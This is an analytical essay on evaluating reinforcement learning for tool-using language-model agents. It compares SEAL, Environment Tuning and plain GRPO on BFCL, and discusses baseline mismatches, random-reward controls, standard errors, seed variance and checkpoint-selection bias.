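Environment Tuning's lead over plain GRPO is three times as large in Lu and colleagues' paper as in Hu and colleagues', almost entirely because the baselines differ. Plain GRPO scored 13.33 points higher in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Of that gap, 7.00 points existed before training. The other 6.33 came from training, which added 16.75 points in Hu and colleagues' run and 10.42 in Lu and colleagues'.

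### Why the untrained model scored 7% in one paper and 14% in the other

The most likely cause is the prompt format. Hu and colleagues ask for each tool call as a JSON object between two tags, which is Qwen2.5's own format. Lu and colleagues use a more demanding format, in which the model has to write its reasoning between one pair of tags, then either a list of calls or a reply to the user between another pair.

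An untrained model has many chances to get an unfamiliar format wrong in a long conversation. Suppose a conversation takes ten calls and fails if any call is unreadable. If the model makes a format error in 6.7% of its calls, only half of its conversations avoid one (0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50), which would be enough to reduce a score of 14% to 7%.

Lu and colleagues' results support this explanation. The first stage of Environment Tuning rewards only the right format and calls with valid names and arguments, whether or not the agent does what the user asked. This stage alone raised the score from 7.00% to 15.50%, slightly above the score of Hu and colleagues' untrained model. The other three stages added 21.42 points, close to the 23.00-point gain that Hu and colleagues measured for the whole method. The evidence isn't conclusive, because choosing valid arguments takes more skill than formatting. Lu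 and colleagues also don't state which prompt their untrained model received.

Differences in decoding may also have contributed. Hu and colleagues test at temperature 0, while Lu and colleagues probably used a higher temperature, which gives a weak model more chances to make mistakes. Many of Lu and colleagues' category scores end in thirds of a point, such as 9.33%, as you would expect from averaging three passes through 100 examples, and averaging is useful only if the passes differ.

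The test examples probably differ too, since each group made its own split. That could shift a score by a point or two, but 7 points would be a large shift. Overlap between training and test scenarios can't explain the gap, because the model hadn't yet been trained on any of them.

The difference is reversed for ToolACE-2, an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained to use tools. It started at 37.99% in Lu and colleagues' tests and 32.00% in Hu and colleagues'. Nearly all of this gap comes from the Long Context category, where the model scored 43.75% and 22.00%, respectively. Hu and colleagues limited prompts to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off information the model needed.

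This gap changes which method ranks higher. Environment Tuning brought ToolACE-2 to 47.18% in Lu and colleagues' tests but only 43.25% in Hu and colleagues' tests, where SEAL brought it to 46.75%. SEAL therefore leads by 3.50 points when the same group tests both methods, but comparing its score with the 47.18% from the original paper would put Environment Tuning slightly ahead.

### Why plain GRPO gained less

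The two groups also mean different things by plain GRPO. Hu and colleagues' version uses the verifier's 0 or 1 as the reward. Lu and colleagues' version gives 90% of the weight to the progress reward, which is the share of turns that pass, and 10% to the format. Lu and colleagues' 19.50-point lead over plain GRPO therefore excludes the progress reward's effect, while Hu and colleagues' 6.25-point lead includes it. If the progress reward helps, this difference should have made Lu and colleagues' lead the smaller one.

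Stability is a more promising explanation. In one of Lu and colleagues' runs without the curriculum, accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points in about 60 steps. After step 70, the updates became enormous and accuracy fell back towards its starting level. They present this collapse as a reason to train in stages. Hu and colleagues' plain GRPO also peaked near step 60 but then fell only slightly, so the collapse isn't inevitable on these tasks.

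The settings differ in ways that could matter. Lu and colleagues set GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model to 0.1, 100 times the 0.001 that Hu and colleagues used. Lu and colleagues found that the weaker penalty only delayed a collapse in the second stage of their own method. A strong penalty can also slow learning, especially if the reference model is bad at the required format. Nobody has varied the prompt, the reward and the penalty one at a time, so we can't attribute the 6.33 points to any of them.

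Lu and colleagues' scores come from the first public version of their paper, from October 2025. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but its abstract there makes the same claims without scores, so it doesn't settle the discrepancy. For now, 6.25 points is the better estimate of what Environment Tuning adds for this model, because it uses the stronger baseline and the trained agent matched its original score.

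### Understated baselines in better-known work

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in much more popular research. They examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including some that reported gains from a single training example, from random rewards, or from rewarding a model's own confidence. Most of the papers gave the untrained model a score well below the official figure from Qwen's developers. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly. Better prompts, the recommended temperature and a program that reads answers correctly could have produced the same improvement without training.

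A low starting score makes weak training signals look especially good. If a model loses half its score to formatting errors, almost any training that makes its formatting more consistent will appear to work, even if the reward has little to do with the task.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, examined several of these surprising claims, including that one example can match a whole dataset and that the reward needn't be very accurate. They trace the conflicting conclusions to how well the model already suits the task, so a result from a model that is close to solving the problems may not carry over to one that isn't.

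On BFCL, part of a reported gain may come from the agent learning to write calls that the benchmark can parse. Developers can control for this with little extra work. They can test the untrained model with several prompts, including its native tool format, and subtract its best score from the trained agent's. They can also train one agent with a reward for format alone, as the first stage of Environment Tuning effectively does. Any gain beyond that agent's score is harder to dismiss as better formatting.

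### What SEAL's baseline shares

A matched baseline is a stronger safeguard because an awkward prompt lowers both agents' starting scores. However, the comparison can still favor a method with a special stage for learning the format. That method will overcome the awkward prompt faster than plain GRPO, so its lead will look larger than it would under a natural prompt.

Hu and colleagues compare SEAL with two other ways of training the same model. The table lists what each shares with SEAL:

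| | Plain GRPO | Environment Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Same | Same |
| Training examples | Same 400 | Same 400 |
| Rollouts and optimizer settings | Same, with 8 rollouts per prompt | Its own published recipe |
| Reward | Same 0 or 1 | Progress reward |
| Test | Same | Same |
| Length of the starting prompt | About 6% shorter than SEAL's | Not reported |
| Time per training step | Shorter (SEAL takes 7.1% longer) | Not reported |

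The difference in running time is too small to explain SEAL's lead. In separate timing runs, the median step took 281.7 seconds with plain GRPO and 301.6 seconds with SEAL, so plain GRPO could fit about four extra steps into the time SEAL needs for 60. Those steps probably wouldn't have helped, because plain GRPO's accuracy was already falling by then, while SEAL's was still rising.

Tuning effort is harder to match. Hu and colleagues developed SEAL's rules on a separate set of tasks, and plain GRPO has no labels or templates to develop. But both agents use a learning rate and a penalty strength, and the same values may not suit both equally well. A stricter comparison would tune each method separately, with the same number of trials.

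### SEAL's results by type of comparison

Hu and colleagues trained three models with each method:

| Model | Untrained | Plain GRPO | Environment Tuning | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.75% | 9.25% | 11.50% | 14.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.00% | 30.75% | 37.00% | 40.25% |
| ToolACE-2 (8B) | 32.00% | 38.50% | 43.25% | 46.75% |

Plain GRPO is the matched baseline, because its agent differs from SEAL's only in SEAL's additions and random variation between training runs. SEAL leads it by 4.75, 9.50 and 8.25 points, and is ahead in all four BFCL categories for every model. This comparison is the best evidence that the additions help.

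Hu and colleagues also report that SEAL's total gain is 1.6 to 2.4 times that of plain GRPO. This ratio is less reliable than SEAL's lead over GRPO in percentage points because it depends on the untrained score. If Qwen2.5-7B had started at 7.00% and both trained agents had finished where they did, its ratio would drop from 1.6 to 1.4, but SEAL's lead would still be 9.50 points.

The comparison between SEAL and Environment Tuning is between two complete training methods. SEAL leads by 2.50 to 3.50 points overall and in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and category. This result could help a developer choose between the methods, but it can't be used to tell which component matters, because they differ in their reward, hints and task order. SEAL also needs less manual work, since Environment Tuning relies on hints that people wrote for each group of tools.

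Hu and colleagues also list scores for other models, which serve only as reference points. These models differ in size and training data, and they may not have been tested on exactly the same examples. GPT-4o's category scores include half points, such as 55.50%, which a single pass through 100 examples can't produce. Half points would be possible with the full 200 examples per category, half of which SEAL used for training.

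The choice of reference scores can also change the conclusion. Hu and colleagues note that ToolACE-2 with SEAL passes GPT-4o, which they list at 42.50%, but Lu and colleagues list GPT-4o at 51.00%, which would put it ahead. xLAM-2-3b, with only 3 billion parameters, scores 58.38%, well above every SEAL agent. Its developers trained it on a large set of synthetic tool-use conversations, so its higher score doesn't count against SEAL as a way to learn from 400 examples, though it does mean that 400 examples with good feedback can't replace much more data.

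### The interaction in SEAL's ablation

An ablation removes parts of a method to find out which ones matter. SEAL uses its error labels in two ways, to choose recovery guidance and to decide how much each rollout counts. Hu and colleagues trained three more Qwen2.5-7B agents in which one or both of these no longer depended on the labels:

| | Same weight for all failures | Weights based on labels |
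|---|---|---|
| Fixed guidance | 34.75% | 35.50% |
| Guidance based on labels | 34.50% | 40.25% |

Starting from the agent that uses the labels for neither purpose, label-based weights add 0.75 points and label-based guidance subtracts 0.25. If the two effects simply added up, the full method would score 35.25%. It scored 40.25%, and the difference is the *interaction*:

$$I = 40.25 - 34.50 - 35.50 + 34.75 = 5.00$$

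Hu and colleagues suggest that better guidance produces successes in groups where every attempt would otherwise have failed, so the weights can have an effect.

The results by category only partly fit this. The same calculation gives an interaction of 11 points in Base, 7 in Long Context, 3 in Missing Parameters and −1 in Missing Functions. Groups in which every attempt failed should be rarest in Base, the easiest category, yet the interaction is largest there. Counting how many groups in each of the four runs had both successes and failures would be a more direct test.

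The estimate of the interaction is also sensitive to noise, because it combines four runs and depends almost entirely on one high score. The other three scores lie within a point of one another. If a second run of the full method scored 37%, the estimate would fall to 1.75 points.

None of the four agents is plain GRPO. Even the weakest had SEAL's schema cues, and "same weight" means that every failure counts 1.5 times as much as a success. SEAL's 9.50-point lead over plain GRPO therefore breaks down as follows:

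$$9.50 = 4.00 - 0.25 + 0.75 + 5.00$$

The 4.00-point gap between plain GRPO and the 34.75% agent may come from the fixed cues or from the heavier weight on failures, which requires no diagnosis. Training plain GRPO with failures weighted by 1.5 would separate the two effects.

### How EnvHarness matches the number of environments

Huang and colleagues needed different controls because EnvHarness changes the training environments. They compared skills, the short pieces of advice that an agent takes into the test, from several sources, including the original environments and existing systems that generate new ones. Each source had the same starting tasks, number of environments and procedure for extracting skills.

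EnvHarness used the same model to design its environments and to learn from them. This was Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite for household and web tasks and Gemini-3.5-Flash for the rest. Using one model for both roles rules out the possibility that a stronger designer added its own knowledge to the environments.

| Benchmark | No skills | Original environments | Generated environments | EnvHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
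| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 61.7% | 62.4% | 62.6% | 68.3% |
| WebArena (websites) | 38.7% | 38.5% | 39.6% | 41.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 47.7% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 52.6% |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 54.2% | 54.4% | None available | 56.2% |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 46.4% | 45.9% | None available | 49.2% |

The column for original environments shows the effect of skills learned through ordinary practice. On SWE-bench Verified, EnvHarness's skills raised the score by 4.9 points, but skills from ordinary practice alone raised it by 2.2. On WebArena and SpreadsheetBench, skills from ordinary practice lowered the score slightly, so the benefit there depends on changing the environments.

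However, training runs with the same number of environments can use different numbers of rollouts. EnvHarness can take up to 30 rollouts per environment to find a useful modification before the agent learns from it, while an original environment requires no search.

The search also filters for tasks of medium difficulty. A baseline that used the same rollouts to pick original tasks of similar difficulty would test whether the redesign adds anything beyond this filtering.

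Huang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, described earlier, makes a simpler comparison between GRPO in the original environments and GRPO in the modified ones. Training in the modified environments raised success by 6.5 points on familiar types of household task but lowered it by 0.8 points on new types. In WebShop, it raised success by 1.4 points and the average score, which includes partial credit, from 75.6 to 79.2.

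Huang and colleagues reasonably call this loss negligible. The household scores are consistent with test sets of 140 familiar and 134 new tasks, so the gain is nine tasks and the loss is one. The WebShop gain is also small, at about seven tasks out of 500. They trained each agent with a single random seed. They also don't report the model's score before training, so the total gain from reinforcement learning is unknown.

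### Giving the baseline the same information

A baseline can use the same examples and number of rollouts as a hinted agent and still receive less information. When developers take hints from worked solutions, the hinted agent learns partly from those solutions, while an agent trained with plain GRPO learns only from whether each attempt passed. The hinted agent may then score higher because the solutions are useful, and a much simpler way of using them might work just as well.

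To test this, developers can fine-tune a copy of the starting model on the same solutions, train it with plain GRPO and test it without help. Its score divides the method's lead into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{method} - \text{plain}}_{\text{total lead}} = \underbrace{(\text{copying} - \text{plain})}_{\text{value of simply copying}} + \underbrace{(\text{method} - \text{copying})}_{\text{value of the method}}$$

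In Penaloza and colleagues' results, described earlier, copying the larger model's actions accounts for only 3.8 points of the best agent's 16.6-point lead over plain reinforcement learning on TravelPlanner. On τ-Bench's retail tasks, copying lowered the score by 0.4 points, so it explains none of the 7.2-point lead.

SEAL does not include a baseline fine-tuned on BFCL's reference calls. This would be easy to run, since anyone who can train with SEAL on BFCL already has those calls. The baseline would have far more information than SEAL's agent, so beating it would be strong evidence for SEAL's method. Even if SEAL lost, it could still be worthwhile in settings where a program can check the result but nobody has written out the steps.

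The extra information in Environment Tuning is mostly facts about the tools. For example, one hint is that a file command accepts names but not paths. Developers could put all these facts in the tool descriptions while training with plain GRPO, then remove them for the test. If this closed most of the 6.25-point gap, the content of the hints would matter much more than their timing or the order of the stages.

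This control also needs testing on unfamiliar tools, because an agent can copy solutions without learning much that transfers. Lu and colleagues found that xLAM-2-8b, which was trained on a large set of synthetic conversations, scored 70.50% on BFCL V3's multi-turn tasks but 5.00% on BFCL V4's web-search tasks. Llama-3.1-8B trained with Environment Tuning scored 28.25% on the multi-turn tasks and 15.00% on web search. This isn't an equal-information comparison, because the two agents had very different amounts of data, but it shows that the ranking can reverse on new tools.

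### Training with random rewards

In the opposite control, the developer removes information by replacing the verifier's verdict with a coin flip and runs the rest of the training as usual. Any improvement must then come from something other than learning which attempts were correct.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that such a reward can't reveal correct answers. Let R be the random reward, C whether the response is correct, X the question and H everything that has happened in training so far. Then

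$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, as in the earlier limit on SEAL's cues. To see why, imagine running the training twice with the same random draws but with two verifiers that disagree about every answer. Nothing in the training consults the verifier, so both runs produce exactly the same model.

Models can improve even when trained with random rewards. Mao and colleagues trained saved copies of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on synthetic arithmetic problems. A copy from the end of the main pre-training phase started at 2.5%. It gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. A slightly later copy, which had begun training on more specialized data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards.

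GRPO may partly explain why training with random rewards can raise a model's score. Random rewards raise each choice's probability as often as they lower it, so on average they should have no effect. But GRPO limits how far one update can raise a choice's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A choice with a probability of 0.9 can therefore rise to 1, while one at 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a problem with two equally good options and found that it drifted towards whichever one the model was already more likely to choose, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not. If a model's most common way of answering is usually right, this drift could raise its score.

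Researchers disagree about how much this explains. Another theory is that the models' training data included the test problems, but Mao and colleagues got large gains on newly generated ones. They also trained two copies of the model on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the later copy gained more, so the starting model matters too.

The prompt also matters. In another experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, one run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run ever exceeded 23%. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may just be learning to produce answers more reliably, which is similar to the formatting problem that Chandak and colleagues found.

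A control needs more than one random-reward run. In the group that gained 26.8 points on average, four of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Across twelve copies from this later phase, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. A developer who ran the control once could conclude that random rewards have no effect or that they account for the entire reported gain. Reporting only the best run would be even more misleading. In the experiment with identical responses, one group of 16 runs had a best score of 80.0% but an average gain of only 4.5 points.

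Neither Hu and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report a random-reward control on BFCL. To run one for plain GRPO, the developer would only need to replace the reward with a random one. SEAL would need more changes because the verifier also influences its labels, which set the weights and the guidance. The developer would also have to assign labels at random, for example by shuffling them among rollouts from different tasks, and fix the stopping point in advance instead of choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score.

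## Random variation and the choice of checkpoint

SEAL's 9.50-point lead over plain GRPO comes from 38 more successes on 400 test examples. A different sample of 400 examples or a second training run with the same settings would have given a somewhat different lead. Hu and colleagues trained each agent only once, so they couldn't measure the variation between runs, but their scores are enough to estimate how much the lead depends on the sample of examples.

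### Standard errors for 400 examples

If an agent succeeds on a share p of n test examples, the *standard error* of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

It measures how much the score would typically vary from one random set of n similar examples to another. For SEAL's agent, p is 0.4025 and n is 400, so the standard error is 2.45 points. For the plain GRPO agent it is 2.31 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.45² + 2.31²) ≈ 3.37 points. The same method gives these results for SEAL's main comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B:

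| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate ÷ standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over plain GRPO | 9.50 points | 3.37 | 2.8 | 2.9 to 16.1 |
| Lead over Environment Tuning | 3.25 points | 3.44 | 0.9 | −3.5 to 10.0 |
| Interaction in the ablation | 5.00 points | 4.80 | 1.0 | −4.4 to 14.4 |

Researchers usually want an estimate to be at least two standard errors from zero. If SEAL's agent and the GRPO agent were equally good, a gap of at least 2.8 standard errors would occur about once in 200 comparisons. A gap as large as the one between SEAL and Environment Tuning would occur about a third of the time if those two agents were equally good.

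This calculation overstates the uncertainty because it does not account for both agents having taken the same test. It also treats four versions of one scenario as unrelated examples and leaves out the randomness of training, which both understate the uncertainty.

### Comparing two agents task by task

When two agents take the same test, neither can get an easier set of tasks by luck. A paired comparison makes use of this. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, with these invented results:

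| | Agent B passes | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A passes** | 25 | 15 |
| **Agent A fails** | 5 | 55 |

Agent A scores 40% and Agent B scores 30%. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the 10-point difference is 6.7 points, so the lead is only 1.5 standard errors. But the agents had the same result on 80 of the tasks, and the lead comes entirely from the other 20. If only A passes b of the n tasks and only B passes c of them, the paired standard error is

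$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here it is √(20 − 1) / 100, or 4.4 points, so the same lead is now 2.3 standard errors.

Hu and colleagues saved each agent's result on every example, so they could do this calculation, but the paper gives only totals. If SEAL's agent solved every example the GRPO agent solved, plus 38 more, the paired standard error would be 1.5 points and the lead would be 6.5 standard errors. If the two agents' successes were unrelated, the standard error would be 3.4 points, as before. The actual standard error is probably between the two, since some examples are harder than others for both agents.

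Pairing the results by example could also settle the comparison with Environment Tuning, where SEAL leads by 13 examples. That lead would reach two standard errors if the two agents' results differed on at most 41 of the 400 examples. If their successes were unrelated, their results would differ on about 190.

### Four versions of one scenario

The 400 examples come from only 100 scenarios, each with one version in every category. If SEAL's agent has learned to look up airport codes, it may beat the GRPO agent on all four versions of the flight task. Those four wins would be weaker evidence than wins on four unrelated tasks.

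Let ρ be the correlation between the agents' differences on two versions of the same scenario. With four versions, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 3ρ). At ρ = 0.3, it rises from 3.37 points to 4.6, and SEAL's lead over plain GRPO falls from 2.8 standard errors to 2.0. At ρ = 1, each scenario counts as a single example and the lead falls to 1.4 standard errors.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the error bands on their training curves ignore this dependence. The remedy is to average the difference between the two agents within each scenario and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. This also accounts for the pairing.

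### Variation between training runs

We cannot calculate from the test results what would have happened if the developers had trained the agents again. A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In GRPO, it can affect the order of the tasks and the rollouts that the agent samples. Small differences between training runs can grow because each update changes the rollouts that the agent learns from next.

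Suppose repeated training would change each agent's true success rate with a standard deviation of σ. With one run per agent, the variance of the difference grows by 2σ². Starting from the 3.37 points above, SEAL's lead over plain GRPO would then look like this:

| σ | Standard error of the lead | Lead ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 points | 2.8 |
| 1 point | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 3 points | 5.4 | 1.8 |
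| 5 points | 7.8 | 1.2 |

Recent studies that repeated reinforcement learning with three seeds mostly found standard deviations near the low end of this range. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools to answer questions about images. The standard deviation was 0.19 points from one starting checkpoint and 1.08 from another. *DAGent* (2026) trained research agents and found standard deviations below 1.6 points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter programming model and 0.5 or less for one with 32 billion.

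If SEAL's runs vary this little, its lead over plain GRPO is fairly safe. But three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% interval extends from about half the estimate to six times it, so even an estimate of 1 point doesn't rule out 5. In other kinds of training, the variation between runs can exceed the sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed and found variation roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

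Small gains can change sign from one seed to the next. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared plain GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Seed | Cue-GRPO's lead with one attempt | Cue-GRPO's lead with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (main experiment) | +1.0 point | +4.4 points |
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The second column compares the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and the third compares the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Both gains would have looked real from the main run alone, but the other two runs support only the gain with 256 attempts.

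A small standard error within one training run does not show that the result will hold in other runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning after training with a reward for accuracy. The effect was statistically significant in each of three runs, but it was positive in two and negative in the third.

Testing the same agent again doesn't solve this problem either, though it does reduce the noise from testing. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) ran BFCL with ten random seeds on each of five models, without retraining them, and found deviations of up to about 3% on multi-turn tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found measurable variation even at temperature 0, the setting Hu and colleagues use for validation. The software that runs the model and the environments caused this variation. Averaging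 several tests of one agent gives a better estimate of that agent's ability, but not of the training method's usual result. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of small agents in a grid world, detecting a 5-point difference between two designs required 43 training seeds with one test per agent and still required 36 with three tests.

The number of training runs needed rises with the square of σ and falls with the square of the gain. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ, each method needs roughly

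$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. If σ is 5 points, each method needs 16 runs to detect a 5-point gain and 100 to detect a 2-point gain. If σ is 1 point, a handful of runs is enough for either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, rejects claims of a 2-point gain in accuracy from a single seed, because the variation between seeds dominates.

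Developers can often use fewer training runs if they pair runs as well as tasks. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO and with a new method, using the same three seeds for both. The new method led by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points. The standard deviation of these leads is 0.26 points. If the runs were independent, the two methods' separate standard deviations would imply 0.59 points.

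### Reporting the best checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, and their test scores vary partly by chance. A developer who reports the highest score therefore tends to report one inflated by chance.

Suppose five checkpoints all have a true success rate of 40%, and the test gives each one either 38% or 42% with equal probability. A checkpoint picked in advance scores 40% on average. The best of the five scores 42% unless all five come out at 38%, which happens once in 32 times, so its average is 41.9%. With noise that follows a normal distribution, the excess keeps growing with the number of checkpoints:

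| Equally good checkpoints | Average excess of the best score | With a standard error of 2.45 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 5.3 |

The excess is smaller in practice. All the checkpoints are tested on the same tasks, so an easy set raises every score without changing which one is highest. If the checkpoints' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves, from 5.3 points to 2.6 with 40 checkpoints. Early checkpoints are also usually too weak to get the highest score.

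Yuan and colleagues evaluated their Feedback-Enriched Environments agents every 5 steps during 200 steps of training, about 40 times per run, and reported the highest score. On BFCL, they trained on file-system and car-control tasks and tested on stock-trading and travel tasks, so the agents hadn't practised the test tasks. But they don't describe a separate set of tasks for choosing the checkpoint. They seem to have chosen it using the test tasks, so the reported score is probably somewhat too high.

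Yuan and colleagues also used this rule for agents trained in the standard environments. If both training curves have the same shape and noise level, the excess is the same on average and cancels out of the difference.

Reporting each agent's best checkpoint inflates its score, and this bias doesn't cancel out in a comparison if the agents' training curves differ. Suppose one agent stops improving early and has 20 equally good checkpoints, while the other is still improving at the end and has only two near its best. With 2 points of noise in each score, the first agent's peak is too high by 3.7 points on average and the second's by 1.1. The resulting bias of 2.6 points is almost as large as the 2.82-point average gain that Yuan and colleagues report. The bias could also work against their method, because they found in a separate experiment that standard training was less stable, and a noisier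 baseline would have a more inflated peak. Publishing the score at every checkpoint, or at one fixed in advance, would show how much the choice matters.

Choosing the best of several methods inflates a score in the same way. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of a self-improving system that detects fake medical images, the best configuration scored 87.0. Two more runs of the same configuration scored 76.5 and 74.5. The three runs averaged 79.3, which was no better than a system that hadn't learned anything.

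### Choosing the checkpoint on other tasks

The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one set of tasks and report its score on another. The chosen checkpoint may have done well on the first set partly by chance, but this doesn't inflate its score on the second. If the first set is small, the developer may pick a slightly worse checkpoint, which lowers the reported score.

Hu and colleagues say they chose checkpoints for SEAL and its matched baselines using a development set separate from the 400 evaluation examples. They don't explain where the development tasks came from, although all 800 examples in BFCL's multi-turn set went to either training or evaluation. If the development tasks were also training tasks, the selection could favour checkpoints that had memorized them, but it wouldn't inflate the test score. A published list of the development tasks would show whether any were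 also used for training.

Agrawal and colleagues use two rules to choose a checkpoint for Off-Context GRPO. For the main results, they take the checkpoint after the fourth epoch for every seed, having seen gains on held-out validation problems taper off after that point. In a separate comparison of kinds of hints, they take the checkpoint with the best validation score for each seed.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint may affect the baseline. On the Chinese entrance exam problems, plain GRPO scored 44.0% ± 3.2 with the fixed checkpoint and 46.1% ± 0.7 with the best checkpoint for each seed. Choosing the best checkpoint may have avoided some declines late in training. But a difference of about 2 points could also be evaluation noise, since the untrained model, which has no checkpoints to choose from, scored 44.2% in one set of results and 42.0% in the other. Either way, comparing a score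 under one rule with a baseline under the other would be unfair.

A fixed checkpoint prevents researchers from picking the one with the best results, but it can still favour one method. Because plain GRPO peaked earlier than SEAL, a later stopping point would have increased SEAL's lead, and an earlier one would have reduced it.

### A test set saved for the final run

Developers make many other choices after seeing results, including which question to ask. Sagtani and Garg disclosed such a choice in their study of gpu-train-debug, the benchmark of faulty AI training jobs. In a short pilot with Qwen2.5-3B, supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 correct answers raised the score on a set of hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while fifteen steps of GRPO without fine-tuning reached only 0.314. They therefore changed their question from which method works better to what GRPO adds after fine-tuning.

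Before the full run, they wrote down the new question, the agents to train, the statistical tests and the wording they would use for each possible result. For example, they would call a gain of less than about a point "modest but measurable" if its 95% interval excluded zero, and would reserve strong language for gains of at least 5 points. They also planned to evaluate only final checkpoints.

They had also set aside 241 tasks that used different wording and variants of the faults. Before the full run, they searched the pilot's files for these tasks' identifier to confirm that nothing had touched them. The hard tasks were less suitable for a final test because the pilot had already used them. These were the average scores after the full run, with 60 steps of GRPO:

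| Training | Hard tasks | Untouched tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO alone | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The planned tests covered tasks that require a calculation and tasks in which several faults interact. GRPO after fine-tuning added 0.22 points on the hard tasks (95% interval −0.06 to +0.51) and 0.33 points on the untouched ones (+0.02 to +0.68). Sagtani and Garg therefore report no detectable gain on the hard tasks and a modest but measurable gain on the untouched ones.

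The intervals can be this narrow because the comparison is paired, and the two fine-tuned agents scored differently on only 17 of the 200 hard tasks and 24 of the 241 untouched ones. But the intervals account only for the choice of tasks, not for variation between training runs, and each agent was trained once. If repeating the GRPO stage changed the result with a standard deviation of just 0.2 points, about the smallest value in the studies above, the interval for the untouched tasks would include zero. With two main tests, there is also nearly a 10% chance that at least one interval would exclude zero by luck, if the tests were independent.

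Any gain from GRPO was clearly small, but it is much less clear that there was one. The final agent scored 51.8 points higher than the untrained model on the untouched tasks, and fine-tuning alone accounts for 51.5 of those points. Sagtani and Garg suggest that GRPO had little left to learn from. It learns only from differences between attempts, and on 95 of the 160 hard tasks where the fine-tuned agent still made errors, all three attempts got the same score. They don't claim that this holds everywhere. Their demonstrations were perfect because the program that generated the tasks also supplied the answers, and GRPO might add more where good demonstrations are scarce or training lasts longer.
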